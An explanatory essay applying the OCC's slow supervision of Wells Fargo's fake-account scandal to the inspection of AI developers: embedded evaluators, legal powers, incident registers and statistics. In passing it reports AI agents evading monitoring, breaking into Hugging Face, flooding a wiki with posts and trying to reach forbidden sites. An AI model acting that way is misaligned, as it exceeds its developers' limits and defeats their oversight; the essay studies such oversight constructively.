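# Lessons from the Wells Fargo supervisory failure for overseeing AI developers

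## What happened at Wells Fargo and what its inspectors did

Wells Fargo is one of the largest banks in the United States. Between 2002 and 2016, thousands of its employees, under pressure to meet sales targets, opened accounts and ordered cards that customers had not asked for. The bank paid $185 million in 2016 to settle the first government cases, and $3 billion in 2020 to settle the criminal and civil investigations that followed. During the later years of the misconduct, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal agency that supervises national banks, had a resident team of examiners at Wells Fargo. That team was receiving reports of the problem by early 2010 but did not assess how the bank oversaw its sales practices until 2015.

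Anyone who inspects a company that builds advanced AI systems has a reason to study that delay, because trouble at an AI developer may also appear first as many small incidents, scattered across teams and products, each with a plausible explanation. "Inspector" here means anyone, public or private, whose job is to check a firm from the inside, such as a bank examiner, an auditor, or an outside evaluator who works within an AI developer. The Wells Fargo case is useful to inspectors because the supervisors' side of it is public. Most of what follows rests on two documents. *Lessons Learned Review of Supervision of Sales Practices at Wells Fargo* (2017) is the OCC's review of its own conduct. *Prior to 2015, OCC Missed Opportunities to Analyze and Address Inappropriate Sales* (2020) is an audit by Treasury OIG, the inspector general of the Treasury Department, to which the OCC belongs.

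### The sales goal and the fake accounts

The misconduct grew out of the Community Bank, the division that ran the branches and brought in more than half of the company's revenue. Its strategy was cross-selling, which means selling more products to existing customers. The problems were the size of the goal and what managers did to reach it, not cross-selling itself. A 2010 workpaper in the OCC's files lists "Going for Gr-Eight" as the bank's second strategic initiative for 2006, which aimed to double the number of products per customer to eight. A product could be a current account, savings account, credit card or debit card. The bank counted products by household, and Treasury OIG's timeline gives a record average of 6.06 for the second quarter of 2010.

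After the 2016 settlements, the bank's independent directors hired a law firm to investigate. The resulting *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (Wells Fargo, 2017) describes how the goal reached the branches. The division's leaders set yearly sales plans, which staff commonly called "50/50 plans" because the leaders expected only half of the regions to be able to meet them. The leaders passed the goals down to regions, districts and branches, and managers at each level ranked employees against one another. Bonuses and promotions depended on the results. In some areas, senior bankers called their subordinates several times a day to ask for sales figures.

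Employees who could not sell enough real products made some up. *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Fines Wells Fargo $100 Million* (2016), from the federal consumer finance regulator (CFPB), reports that they opened deposit accounts and applied for credit cards in existing customers' names. They also ordered debit cards and created the PINs themselves, and invented email addresses to enrol people in online banking. The Department of Justice's *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion* adds that they forged signatures, and that they changed customers' contact details so that the customers would not learn of the accounts and the bank's satisfaction surveyors could not reach them.

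The bank tracked the share of new accounts that customers had funded with more than a trivial sum, as a sign of whether they wanted the accounts. So employees moved money from customers' real accounts into the unauthorised ones to make it look as if the customers had funded them. The bank called this simulated funding. Sometimes employees deposited their own money and then withdrew it. A transfer could leave the customer's real account short, and the bank would then charge an overdraft fee.

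These practices are all incentive gaming, which means meeting a target, or earning the pay tied to it, by faking or distorting what the target measures. Simulated funding is the most instructive case because the funding rate was meant to catch sales that customers didn't want, and employees faked the funding as well as the sale.

These facts do not all have the same legal standing. In the 2016 settlements, the bank neither admitted nor denied the regulators' findings. In 2020 it admitted a 16-page statement of facts, including that top managers of the Community Bank had known of the gaming since 2002 and that an internal investigator had called it a "growing plague" in 2004. The bank and the government therefore no longer dispute the general picture.

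### How thinly the misconduct was spread

The best-known figure comes from a statement the bank made in August 2017. Wells Fargo (2017) reported that an outside firm had reviewed more than 165 million retail accounts opened between January 2009 and September 2016 and had identified about 3.5 million of them, roughly one in 47, as potentially unauthorised.

The figure of 3.5 million potentially unauthorised accounts came from a deliberately wide screen, so it is not a count of proven frauds. The firm had no record of consent to check, so it looked at how customers had used each account and flagged the patterns that unauthorised accounts tend to show. A savings account that a customer opens willingly and then forgets shows much the same pattern. The bank said the method "errs on the side of customers" and thought it likely that the total included some properly authorised accounts. The total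 also depended on the details of the method. For accounts opened between May 2011 and mid-2015, the firm first counted about 2.1 million, then 2.55 million after refining its approach. The consumer regulator was just as careful in its own order, CFPB (2016), which refers to 1,534,280 deposit accounts "that may not have been authorized".

Only about 190,000 of the 3.5 million accounts, a little over 5%, incurred fees or charges, and the refunds for them came to $6.1 million, or about $32 an account. A customer who pays nothing for an extra account may never notice it, let alone complain. The people involved were also a small part of the workforce. By September 2016 the bank had dismissed about 5,300 employees for sales violations, out of a total staff of approximately 200,000, according to Treasury OIG.

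An inspector who drew accounts at random would thus have found little wrong with most of them. But problem accounts look rare partly because the figures are averaged over the whole country. Forensic analysts working for the Wells Fargo directors sorted the accounts that might have involved simulated funding by place and date. California and Arizona had far more of them per employee than other states, and the region covering Los Angeles and Orange County ranked first among the bank's regions. The number peaked in the first quarter of 2012, with a slightly lower peak in the third quarter of 2013. The analysts did this work afterwards, using data the bank already held.

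### The supervisors and their instruments

Three federal agencies helped supervise Wells Fargo. The OCC was responsible for the bank, the legal entity that held the accounts. The Federal Reserve was the primary regulator of the bank's parent holding company. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces consumer financial law, opened in July 2011, according to Morrison & Foerster's *CFPB Levies Largest Civil Money Penalty in Agency History*.

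Thomas Curry, then head of the OCC, told the Senate in *Testimony of Thomas J. Curry* (2016) that the duties of the OCC and the CFPB sometimes overlap in banks with more than $10 billion in assets, including on retail sales practices. He explained that under a 2012 agreement the OCC regularly sent the CFPB its examination reports and formal letters. From 2011 the OCC's customer unit also passed on consumer complaints that fell within the CFPB's powers, but whistleblower cases stayed with the OCC. Reports of the same fake account from a customer and a branch employee could therefore go to different agencies.

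The OCC calls its ordinary work with a large bank ongoing supervision. The resident team reads the bank's internal reports, meets its managers and writes regular assessments of its risks. An examination is a planned review of a defined subject, such as fraud controls or the treatment of customers. Examiners interview staff and read policies, and they may also do transaction testing, which means checking a sample of the underlying records rather than the procedure they should follow.

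When the inspectors finish, the OCC normally sends the bank a supervisory letter that officially states its findings and conclusions. The letter may contain one or more matters requiring attention (MRAs). An MRA is a formal written finding that the bank must correct a stated weakness. It calls for the board to acknowledge it immediately and oversee the correction, but it carries no fine. The OCC also issues a yearly report of examination on the whole bank. Curry told the senators that this kind of supervision resolves most problems without formal enforcement.

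If it does not, the agency can issue an order, usually a consent order, which the bank agrees to. Wells Fargo's directors signed the OCC's *Consent Order for a Civil Money Penalty* (2016) without admitting or denying the findings, and waived the bank's right to a hearing and to court review. The OCC agreed not to fine the bank again for the practices it knew about, but it kept the power to proceed against individuals, and in January 2020 it charged five former executives. Such fines go to the US Treasury. A separate cease-and-desist order, issued the same week, listed what the bank had to fix.

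Once the OCC did turn to sales practices, it used these instruments one after another. It examined the Community Bank's management of operational risk in February 2015 and in April sent a letter with a single MRA, on the lack of a formal framework for overseeing sales. In May the city of Los Angeles sued the bank, and the examiners at once began a review of sales practices across the whole company. The review led to five MRAs in June, which concerned the tone set by top management, the missing company-wide programme for overseeing sales, the handling of customer complaints, the branches' own controls, and the internal auditors, who had not combined the separate sales problems into one view of the bank. In July 2016 the OCC wrote that the bank had engaged in "unsafe or unsound" practices, the legal ground for an order. Two months later, about nineteen months after the first examination, the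 five MRAs became part of the cease-and-desist order.

### Timeline

The reviewers at the OCC and the auditors at the inspector general's office reconstructed most of these dates from the supervisory files.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| From 2005 | Wells Fargo's board receives regular reports in which sales violations are the largest group of internal staff complaints. |
| January 2010 | OCC examiners ask the bank's senior managers about the complaints. |
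| October and December 2013 | The *Los Angeles Times* publishes two articles on sales pressure and accounts opened without customers' knowledge. |
| May 2015 | The city of Los Angeles sues the bank. |
| June 2015 | The OCC issues five MRAs on sales practices. |
| September 2016 | The bank settles for $185 million: $100 million to the CFPB, $35 million to the OCC and $50 million to the city and county of Los Angeles. |
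| April 2017 | The OCC publishes the review of its own supervision. |
| September 2020 | The Treasury's inspector general publishes the audit of the OCC. |

The consequences for the bank lasted long after the misconduct had left the news. According to BTW Media, the OCC ended its 2016 sales-practices order in February 2024, and the Federal Reserve, which had capped the bank's growth in 2018, lifted the cap in June 2025 and closed the rest of that case in March 2026.

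### The 2017 review and the 2020 audit

Curry ordered the OCC's review after the 2016 settlement. He gave the job to a unit outside the line that supervised Wells Fargo, and its staff examined supervisory letters, workpapers and plans, as well as the reports the supervision team had received from the bank. They concluded overall that the OCC "did not take timely and effective supervisory actions" after it and the bank had identified significant issues, according to a summary by the law firm Paul Weiss. The reviewers drew nine lessons, including ones on analyzing complaints and whistleblower cases, supervising controls around high-risk incentives, following up on MRAs, keeping clear supervisory records and collaborating between teams.

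Auditors from Treasury OIG, which is outside the OCC, interviewed current and former members of the Wells Fargo team and so heard the examiners' own reasons for what they did, which files alone could not supply. The auditors had planned to start with 2011 but went back to 2009 when they learned of earlier complaints. They mainly found that OCC examiners missed opportunities from 2010 to 2014 to analyse and address problems in the bank's incentive pay, and did not assess the bank's oversight of sales practices until 2015. They blamed this partly on the examiners' insufficient review of the bank's internal complaint data, and believed that an earlier assessment could have shown the size of the problem and led to action sooner.

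The OCC agreed with the findings and reported that it had acted on all nine lessons by June 2018, so the auditors made no recommendations. The auditors checked the paperwork for two of the nine.

The audit is strong evidence of what the examiners did and did not do, because two groups of reviewers reached the same view from the files and the agency it criticised accepted that view. Its claim that earlier work "could have" exposed the problem is weaker, because it is an opinion the auditors formed in hindsight and cannot be tested. In 2020 the bank admitted that certain Community Bank leaders had impeded the OCC's examinations of February and May 2015 by giving information that played down the sales pressure and the scale of the misconduct. An earlier examination might have met the same resistance, although the complaint reports that the team already had in 2010 did not depend on those leaders'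 candour.

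## Who inspects AI developers, and what they may see and demand

The OCC's examiners had the complaint reports in 2010 because a national bank must open its files to its supervisor. Federal law lets them examine all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. The outsiders who now work inside AI developers have no such right. They get access through contracts, and the developer has a large say in what they see.

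### From outside testing to embedded evaluators

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested models shortly before release. OpenAI's post *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes its terms for this work. Testers signed non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviewed and approved what they published. The contract excerpts attached to the post also make the agreement's terms confidential, so a tester bound by them could not freely disclose the limits on its work. OpenAI offered to pay all its testers, though some declined, and said that no payment depended on the results.

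METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, got deeper access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The participating developers let METR use their most capable internal models and told it how they used and monitored AI inside the company. METR assessed each company as a whole instead of a single model, which is closer to what a bank examiner does. But it depended on the companies for most of its non-public information, and they approved what it could disclose.

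That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to work inside OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August, according to *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The two could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but they had an escort on site and used devices that never left the building. They found a flaw that AI agents could have exploited to keep hundreds of their actions out of OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its live safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

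OpenAI received a 61-page report on this work, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. The pilot is good evidence that evaluators can find faults during a short stay with access to code, but it gives outsiders much weaker evidence of how serious those faults were.

### The September pledges and the evaluators' conditions

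In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This was a loss-of-control incident, in which an AI agent acts outside the limits its developer set. Two METR staff members and a researcher from another non-profit investigated it. According to Mother Jones, they had six days on site over three visits. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated well below that of human researchers.

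After details of the attack came out, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, pledged to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside an AI developer with access to some internal systems, records and staff. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a matching pledge on 12 September and promised the evaluators "employee-like access".

Six days later the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter that more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed, among them the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) cites posts in favour of the idea by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and by Elon Musk, and sets out five conditions for making it credible:

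- Evaluators should be independent and keep full editorial control. Developers should not own or govern them or have other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on what they find.
- Each developer should admit several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They should be able to speak to the board without a filter. Redactions should be limited in time and should protect only critical interests, such as security, customers' data and intellectual property.
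- Developers should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators need funding that would survive such conclusions.
- Evaluators should have the access of senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including candid one-to-one talks with relevant staff. Data belonging to customers and other third parties can be an exception.

The condition on retaliation matters because a developer may not invite back an evaluator who annoys it. OCC examiners did not depend on Wells Fargo for invitations, because they worked for the OCC.

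At the end of the month, Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, published *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo argued that tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may appear while a company is using a model internally, long before release. Others depend on the company's procedures, for example whether its monitors cover every use of the model. Apollo concluded that evaluators need access equivalent to an employee's.

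A day later, in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo proposed a design in which the developer makes specific safety claims and the evaluators try to verify or falsify them. Apollo drew on auditing practice in other high-stakes industries and called its principles a minimal starting point. It also warned that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

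Testing a developer's claims is useful when they are precise enough to be proven false, which general assurances usually aren't. But evaluators who do this look hardest at whatever the developer has made claims about. Wells Fargo had no formal framework for overseeing sales, so an inspector who only checked the bank's stated claims might have found little about sales to check. Evaluators who test claims therefore also need some time and access to examine things nobody has made claims about.

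### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* assigns each a different subject, and the terms of the agreements differ a good deal.

Apollo Research has the longest publicly recorded stay inside an AI developer, with six people working at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They are to test whether models try to subvert their developer's controls and whether anyone would notice. The work covers training incentives, safety tests, OpenAI's internal use of its models, and the reasoning that models write out as they work. In the first stage, Apollo can examine selected models, including unreleased ones, and copies saved partway through training. It can also see training data, test results, records of changes to training,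 and behaviour that the monitoring systems flagged.

All this applies only to agreed claims, models and periods. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, but not because it is unfavourable. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names.

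Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal because it dislikes a finding. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees say in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, according to Apollo's announcement, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

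**METR**'s subject is narrower but possibly more revealing. It will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which scores a model's actions and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. METR can sample saved copies of the model, records of its attempts at tasks, and the monitoring records for that run. It sets its own priorities within the agreed access, so it can follow a lead. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in outline on a second assessment, which will test OpenAI's monitors.

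OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the work would be "less expansive" than METR's October proposal, as Mother Jones points out. METR had said that independent experimenters would ideally have the same code and infrastructure access as an employee who studies similar questions.

**Transluce**, a non-profit research lab, has six weeks, starting in early December, to judge OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and similar faults. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms. Transluce's staff can use a few models, at least one of them internal-only, and read the models' raw reasoning. They can also see selected tests, many transcripts from earlier runs, and safety cases, which are written arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Transluce can ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce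 will then publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and approves the individual staff members. OpenAI sees the report in advance and can request the removal of intellectual property and "other non-public information". Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models. The complete report still goes to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions there.

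The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is important because, as Apollo argued in its case for embedding, serious problems may arise in models the public has never used. If Transluce finds such problems, the board committee will know, but everyone else will have to wait to find out.

**Goodfire** specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Its researchers will use its platform to monitor training runs and help correct unwanted behaviour. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The nearest equivalent at a bank would be a consultant. Mowshowitz also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The work may be useful, but Goodfire is partly helping to build what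 it examines, and the forum's letter warned against this kind of tie.

### Does this amount to employee-level access?

If an employee contacts Apollo without prior approval, Apollo has to inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Transluce says that its access is not "employee-level", and several outside researchers made the same complaint about the whole programme in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees whom OpenAI had dismissed, accused the company of quietly retreating from Altman's promise.

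OpenAI responds partly that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Its spokesperson said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and can use a process to get company statements on things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with assessors, said assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models.

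The critics are right that the agreements fall short of the pledge. How much that matters depends on what the inspector wants to know. Training records and monitoring logs are probably better evidence of what the models did than conversations in the office. The analysts who eventually mapped the simulated funding at Wells Fargo worked from account data. But to learn what managers knew and how they responded, an inspector needs to talk to staff. Much of the early warning at the bank came from employees' complaints, and an employee with something to report is unlikely to do so if the company is kept informed. OpenAI also selects the interviewees, so it influences what the inspector hears.

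Reuters reported in October that developers feared evaluators might carry trade secrets to rivals. The summer pilot addressed that fear with escorts, company devices and a review for secrets. A list of approved interviewees does less to protect secrets, since the evaluators are already reading source code and training records.

The November terms are nonetheless better than the earlier ones. Apollo and Transluce can publish the limits on their work and say when a redaction weakens a conclusion, which METR and Redwood could not do freely after their summer pilot. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI has not met Altman's commitment, but he welcomes the programme because the company started it voluntarily.

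### What the law can compel

President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, signed another voluntary commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce these promises in court. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI presents its embedded assessments partly as a way to keep them.

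The European Union has the strongest legal powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind behind products such as ChatGPT. It can demand documents and information from the developer. If those are not enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model, including source code. It can then ask the developer to correct a breach, reduce a serious risk, or restrict or withdraw the model. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

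These powers are considerable, but the Commission uses them case by case. The Act's chapter on general-purpose models does not provide for a resident team or for entry to a developer's offices. The EU's voluntary code of practice for such models calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not define that word.

American state laws mainly require disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The framework has to explain how the developer uses outside assessors, but the Act does not require the developer to give any assessor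 access. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over what it says were 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. It also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank supervisor, to oversee large developers. This office is the closest these laws come to bank supervision, but its main tools are reports and penalties, and it will not station examiners at the companies.

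Reporting duties of this kind help inspectors count incidents, but they leave the developer to decide initially whether an event meets the legal definition. The state may never learn of small failures that mean little individually.

### The case for bank-style supervision

One way to close these gaps would be to give a public agency the powers over AI developers that the OCC has over national banks. The agency would keep a permanent team at each large developer, without needing an invitation, and would have a legal right to records and interviews and the power to order corrections. The developer's staff could approach examiners without going through the company, and the agency could compare what it saw at different developers. An embedded evaluator who finds a serious fault can publish it, subject to redactions, or take it to the board, but the developer then decides whether to fix it.

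The OCC had all of these powers and still did not examine Wells Fargo's sales practices until 2015. More legal power would not have helped examiners who did not use what they had. This is the most awkward objection to creating a new agency, though it is a better argument against expecting too much of one. Once the OCC did act, it turned its findings into a binding order, which no embedded evaluator could have done.

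A second difficulty is that AI examiners would lack the long-settled ideas of a sound control that bank examiners work from. OpenAI's point about missing standards is self-serving but true, and an agency that orders a developer to fix its monitoring needs to know what adequate monitoring is. The agency would also be hiring from the same small pool of specialists as the developers and the evaluators.

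The third problem is secrecy, which the private arrangement may handle better. Bank supervision is confidential, so outsiders learned only from the 2017 review that the OCC had failed to follow up on the complaints. Apollo and Transluce should report within months, and both can describe what OpenAI kept from them. An agency with the OCC's powers and a duty to publish on similar terms would be better than either model, though developers would certainly resist it.

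The table compares the OCC's position with that of the evaluators at OpenAI and with the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

| | OCC at Wells Fargo | Embedded evaluator at OpenAI | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal right of entry | Yes, with a resident team | None; enters by agreement | None in the rules on general-purpose models; can require access to the model |
| Right to records | All of the bank's affairs | Agreed models and records; OpenAI decides on further requests | Documents and information needed to check compliance, and source code |
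| Power to order correction | MRAs, then formal orders and fines | None; can publish, and Transluce can go to a board committee | Can request corrections or withdrawal of a model, with fines for refusal |
| Confidentiality | Examinations confidential; formal orders usually public | Public reports after OpenAI has requested redactions | Must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
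| Who pays | Banks, through fees to the OCC | Varies; Transluce takes no payment, and OpenAI covers its computing costs | The EU budget |
| Who appoints | The OCC assigns its own examiners | OpenAI chooses the organisations and approves Transluce's staff | The Commission uses its own staff or appoints experts |

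## Collecting and counting small failures

An inspector with good access receives many minor reports, most of which prove little on their own. These reports are weak signals, which may prove a great deal when counted together. OCC examiners had plenty of weak signals from Wells Fargo, many of them already in numbers, but still judged the problem small. That judgement depended largely on which numbers they compared.

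### The bank's numbers

Since 2004 Wells Fargo had run EthicsLine, an internal channel for staff to report suspected misconduct. In December 2009 an OCC examiner read the EthicsLine report for the first three quarters of the year, which listed 521 complaints of sales-integrity violations. Treasury OIG found that those cases led to 180 dismissals or resignations over incentive gaming. The fourth-quarter report listed 667 complaints and 242 departures.

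Someone who took 667 for a single quarter's complaints would see an explosion. It is more likely a running total for the year, because the auditors' timeline gives the figure "as of" the fourth quarter. On that reading, the bank received about 174 complaints a quarter until September and 146 in the last three months, so the rate had actually dipped. What should have worried an inspector was the level. In both reports the departures came to more than a third of the complaints, which is a lot if the complaints were mostly noise. (One case can cost several people their jobs, so this is only a rough guide to how many complaints were true.)

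The OCC's summary for the second quarter of 2010 recorded 1,783 EthicsLine reports, 82 dismissals and 707 cases still pending. Sales quality and incentive gaming were the most common subject, though it is unclear from the wording whether all 707 pending cases concerned sales.

In January 2014, after the *Los Angeles Times* articles, the bank's managers told examiners that they had dismissed 30 employees. Examiners later explained to the auditors that they had considered this immaterial for a bank with approximately 200,000 staff. Thirty is indeed only 0.015% of 200,000. But several other counts of people who lost their jobs were possible:

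| People | What the figure covers | Share of 200,000 staff |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Dismissals the managers described in January 2014 | 0.015% |
| 230 | Dismissals and resignations by the end of the bank's investigation of simulated funding in 2014 | 0.12% |
| 242 | Departures over incentive gaming in the 2009 EthicsLine cases | 0.12% |
| 1,000 to 2,000 a year | Dismissals for sales misconduct in the Community Bank, as the OCC alleged in 2020 | 0.5% to 1% a year |

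The examiners did not hear of the 230 until May 2015. When the OCC charged five former executives in 2020, it alleged that even this figure was a misrepresentation and that the true number was 1,000 to 2,000 every year. The roughly 5,300 dismissals that the bank had made by September 2016 are consistent with that allegation. The examiners didn't need to wait for the allegation, because the bank's reports for 2009 already showed eight times as many departures as the 30 that the managers mentioned in 2014.

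The denominator was at least as misleading. The 200,000 staff included many people who never opened customer accounts, and all 30 dismissed employees had worked in the Los Angeles region. The natural comparison was with branch staff in that region who had sales goals. If there were 5,000 of them (a number invented for the example), 30 dismissals would be 0.6%, forty times the rate the examiners had in mind.

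A dismissal also comes only after somebody has noticed the cheating and reported it, and the bank has investigated and concluded that it happened. Cases drop out at every step, so the number of dismissals is a minimum for the amount of misconduct and gives little indication of how much more there was.

Neither the OCC nor the bank was well placed to connect the individual whistleblower cases. The OCC kept them in the systems of three business units. Only one system covered all the cases, and it did not record their outcomes. In response to an MRA of March 2010, the bank's managers centralised complaint handling but left out whistleblower referrals.

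### One register

The obvious fix is a single register of every incident, whether it was reported by staff, customers, automated monitors, outside researchers or the press. The register should include near misses, which are failures that did no harm because of luck or a later safeguard. An AI agent that tries to reach a forbidden website and is blocked by a firewall is a near miss. The blocked attempt shows the same thing about the agent as a successful one would, and near misses will usually be more common than failures that do harm.

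The entries need common fields so that they can be counted together. The table fills in a few for two events, the Los Angeles dismissals and an episode in which OpenAI's agents posted on an abandoned website. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on the site, a wiki that had seen about 20 edits in the previous decade.

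| Field | Los Angeles dismissals | Wiki posts by OpenAI's agents |
|---|---|---|
| When it became public | October 2013 | September 2026 |
| Who brought it to light | Journalists, after the bank had acted on complaints | Outside researchers, though OpenAI already knew |
| Where | Branches in the Los Angeles region | Models and teams not public |
| Limit broken | Opened accounts that customers never used; tried to manipulate satisfaction surveys | Wrote to an outside website |
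| Number of acts | 30 people dismissed; number of accounts not public | About 17,000 posts |
| Activity over the same period | Accounts opened by those branches; not public | Agent runs with internet access; not public |

People tend to leave the last row blank, but the failure rate can't be calculated without it. The inspector should choose a unit that matches the opportunity to fail. For a bank, this might be accounts opened. For AI agents, it could be runs, hours of work or actions taken with internet access. Staff numbers were a poor choice at Wells Fargo because most of the staff had little opportunity to commit the failures being counted.

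Someone also has to check how entries are classified. In a 2010 examination, the OCC found that the outside vendor that first sorted EthicsLine cases had often put them in the wrong category, and the bank's investigators had to sort them again. An inspector should therefore keep the original description next to the category, to be able to re-sort old entries when the categories change. Several reports of one event should stay linked, so that the event is counted once and the record still shows that several people complained.

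The inspector can then break the rates down by branch and region at a bank, or by model version, training run or test environment at an AI developer. Forensic analysts eventually used this kind of breakdown to trace Wells Fargo's simulated funding mostly to California and Arizona.

The OCC has since built part of this for itself. A single office has recorded and tracked whistleblower cases since May 2017, analysts look for trends in the written cases every month, and examiners must analyse complaints at each large bank at least once a year.

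### What other banks looked like

A firm's failure rate is easier to judge beside the same rate at similar firms. The OCC collected rates from other banks only after the scandal, when it reviewed sales practices at more than 40 of them from 2016. Joseph Otting, who by then headed the agency, told the Senate that about 10,000 of the 500 to 600 million accounts opened over three years were unauthorised, according to American Banker's *Banks took wide-ranging actions to head off more sales abuses*. That is at most one account in 50,000. At Wells Fargo it was one in 47, so on the face of it the bank's rate was more than a thousand times as high.

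The true gap must be smaller, because the Wells Fargo figure came from a deliberately wide screen, while the OCC's count seems to rest on whether banks could show that the customer had agreed. Reports of Otting's testimony also disagree. The Los Angeles Times (2018) reported 20,000 problem accounts, of which less than half were potentially unauthorised, while regreport.info's *Otting* (2018) put the unauthorised share at fewer than 20%, which would be under 4,000. It is also unclear how many accounts the OCC reviewed. American Banker writes that it reviewed all those hundreds of millions, but the Los Angeles Times describes them only as the number the banks had opened. If examiners tested a sample, the rate at the other banks was higher than one in 50,000. Even if the gap is overstated by a factor of 20, Wells Fargo's rate would still be more than fifty times that of its peers.

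The review also produced 252 MRAs, but that count would make a poor baseline because it depends on how hard inspectors look and what they object to. American Banker's *OCC’s Otting in congressional hot seat* reports that Otting cautioned a congresswoman against reading the MRAs as a sign of fake accounts. Common problems at the other banks included short-term sales promotions without adequate risk controls and weak procedures for opening accounts, according to American Banker's *Wells Fargo not alone*. A bank can have both problems without having any fake accounts.

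The OCC could probably have made a rougher comparison in 2010. It also supervised the other large national banks, and could have asked each one how many complaints about sales it received from staff per thousand branch employees. An evaluator who works at only one AI developer can't make this kind of comparison. METR has assessed several developers and might be able to, if the developers agreed on what to count.

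### Adding up counts that look normal

Suppose an inspector tracks ten types of incident at an AI developer and, based on past quarters, expects two of each per quarter. In one quarter, each type occurs four times.

The standard model for counts like these is the Poisson distribution, which describes how many events occur in a fixed period if they happen independently and at a steady average rate. If the average is λ, the chance of exactly *i* events is e^(−λ) λ^*i* / *i*!. For one type, with λ = 2, the chance of four or more is

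1 − e^(−2) (1 + 2 + 2 + 4/3) ≈ 0.14.

A count of four would occur by chance in about one of every seven quarters, so each team can honestly reply that its number is within the normal range.

However, the total is 40, and the inspector expected 20. If the types are independent, the total also follows a Poisson distribution, with λ = 20, and the chance of 40 or more is about 5 in 100,000. Chance variation raises some counts and lowers others, so it largely cancels out in the total and very rarely raises all ten counts together.

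The same arithmetic shows why the inspector should set a threshold for opening an inquiry before seeing the quarter's figures. An inspector who reacts whenever any one type reaches four will have reason to react in 79% of normal quarters, and will soon stop reacting. A threshold of 32 for the total would raise a false alarm in fewer than one normal quarter in a hundred. A single type would have to reach seven to be that unusual. Nothing in the auditors' account suggests that the OCC had any such threshold for gaming complaints, so staff could debate afresh whether each new figure mattered.

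The 5 in 100,000 is fragile, though, because it depends on two assumptions that an AI developer may well violate. One faulty test environment can let many agents out at once, so that incidents arrive in groups. And the expected number is itself a guess when the technology has only a short record. Changing either assumption makes a large difference:

| Assumption | Chance of 40 or more incidents |
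|---|---|
| 20 expected, all independent | 5 in 100,000 |
| 25 expected, all independent | 3 in 1,000 |
| 20 expected, but incidents come in pairs | 3 in 1,000 |
| 20 expected, but incidents come in fours | 3 in 100 |

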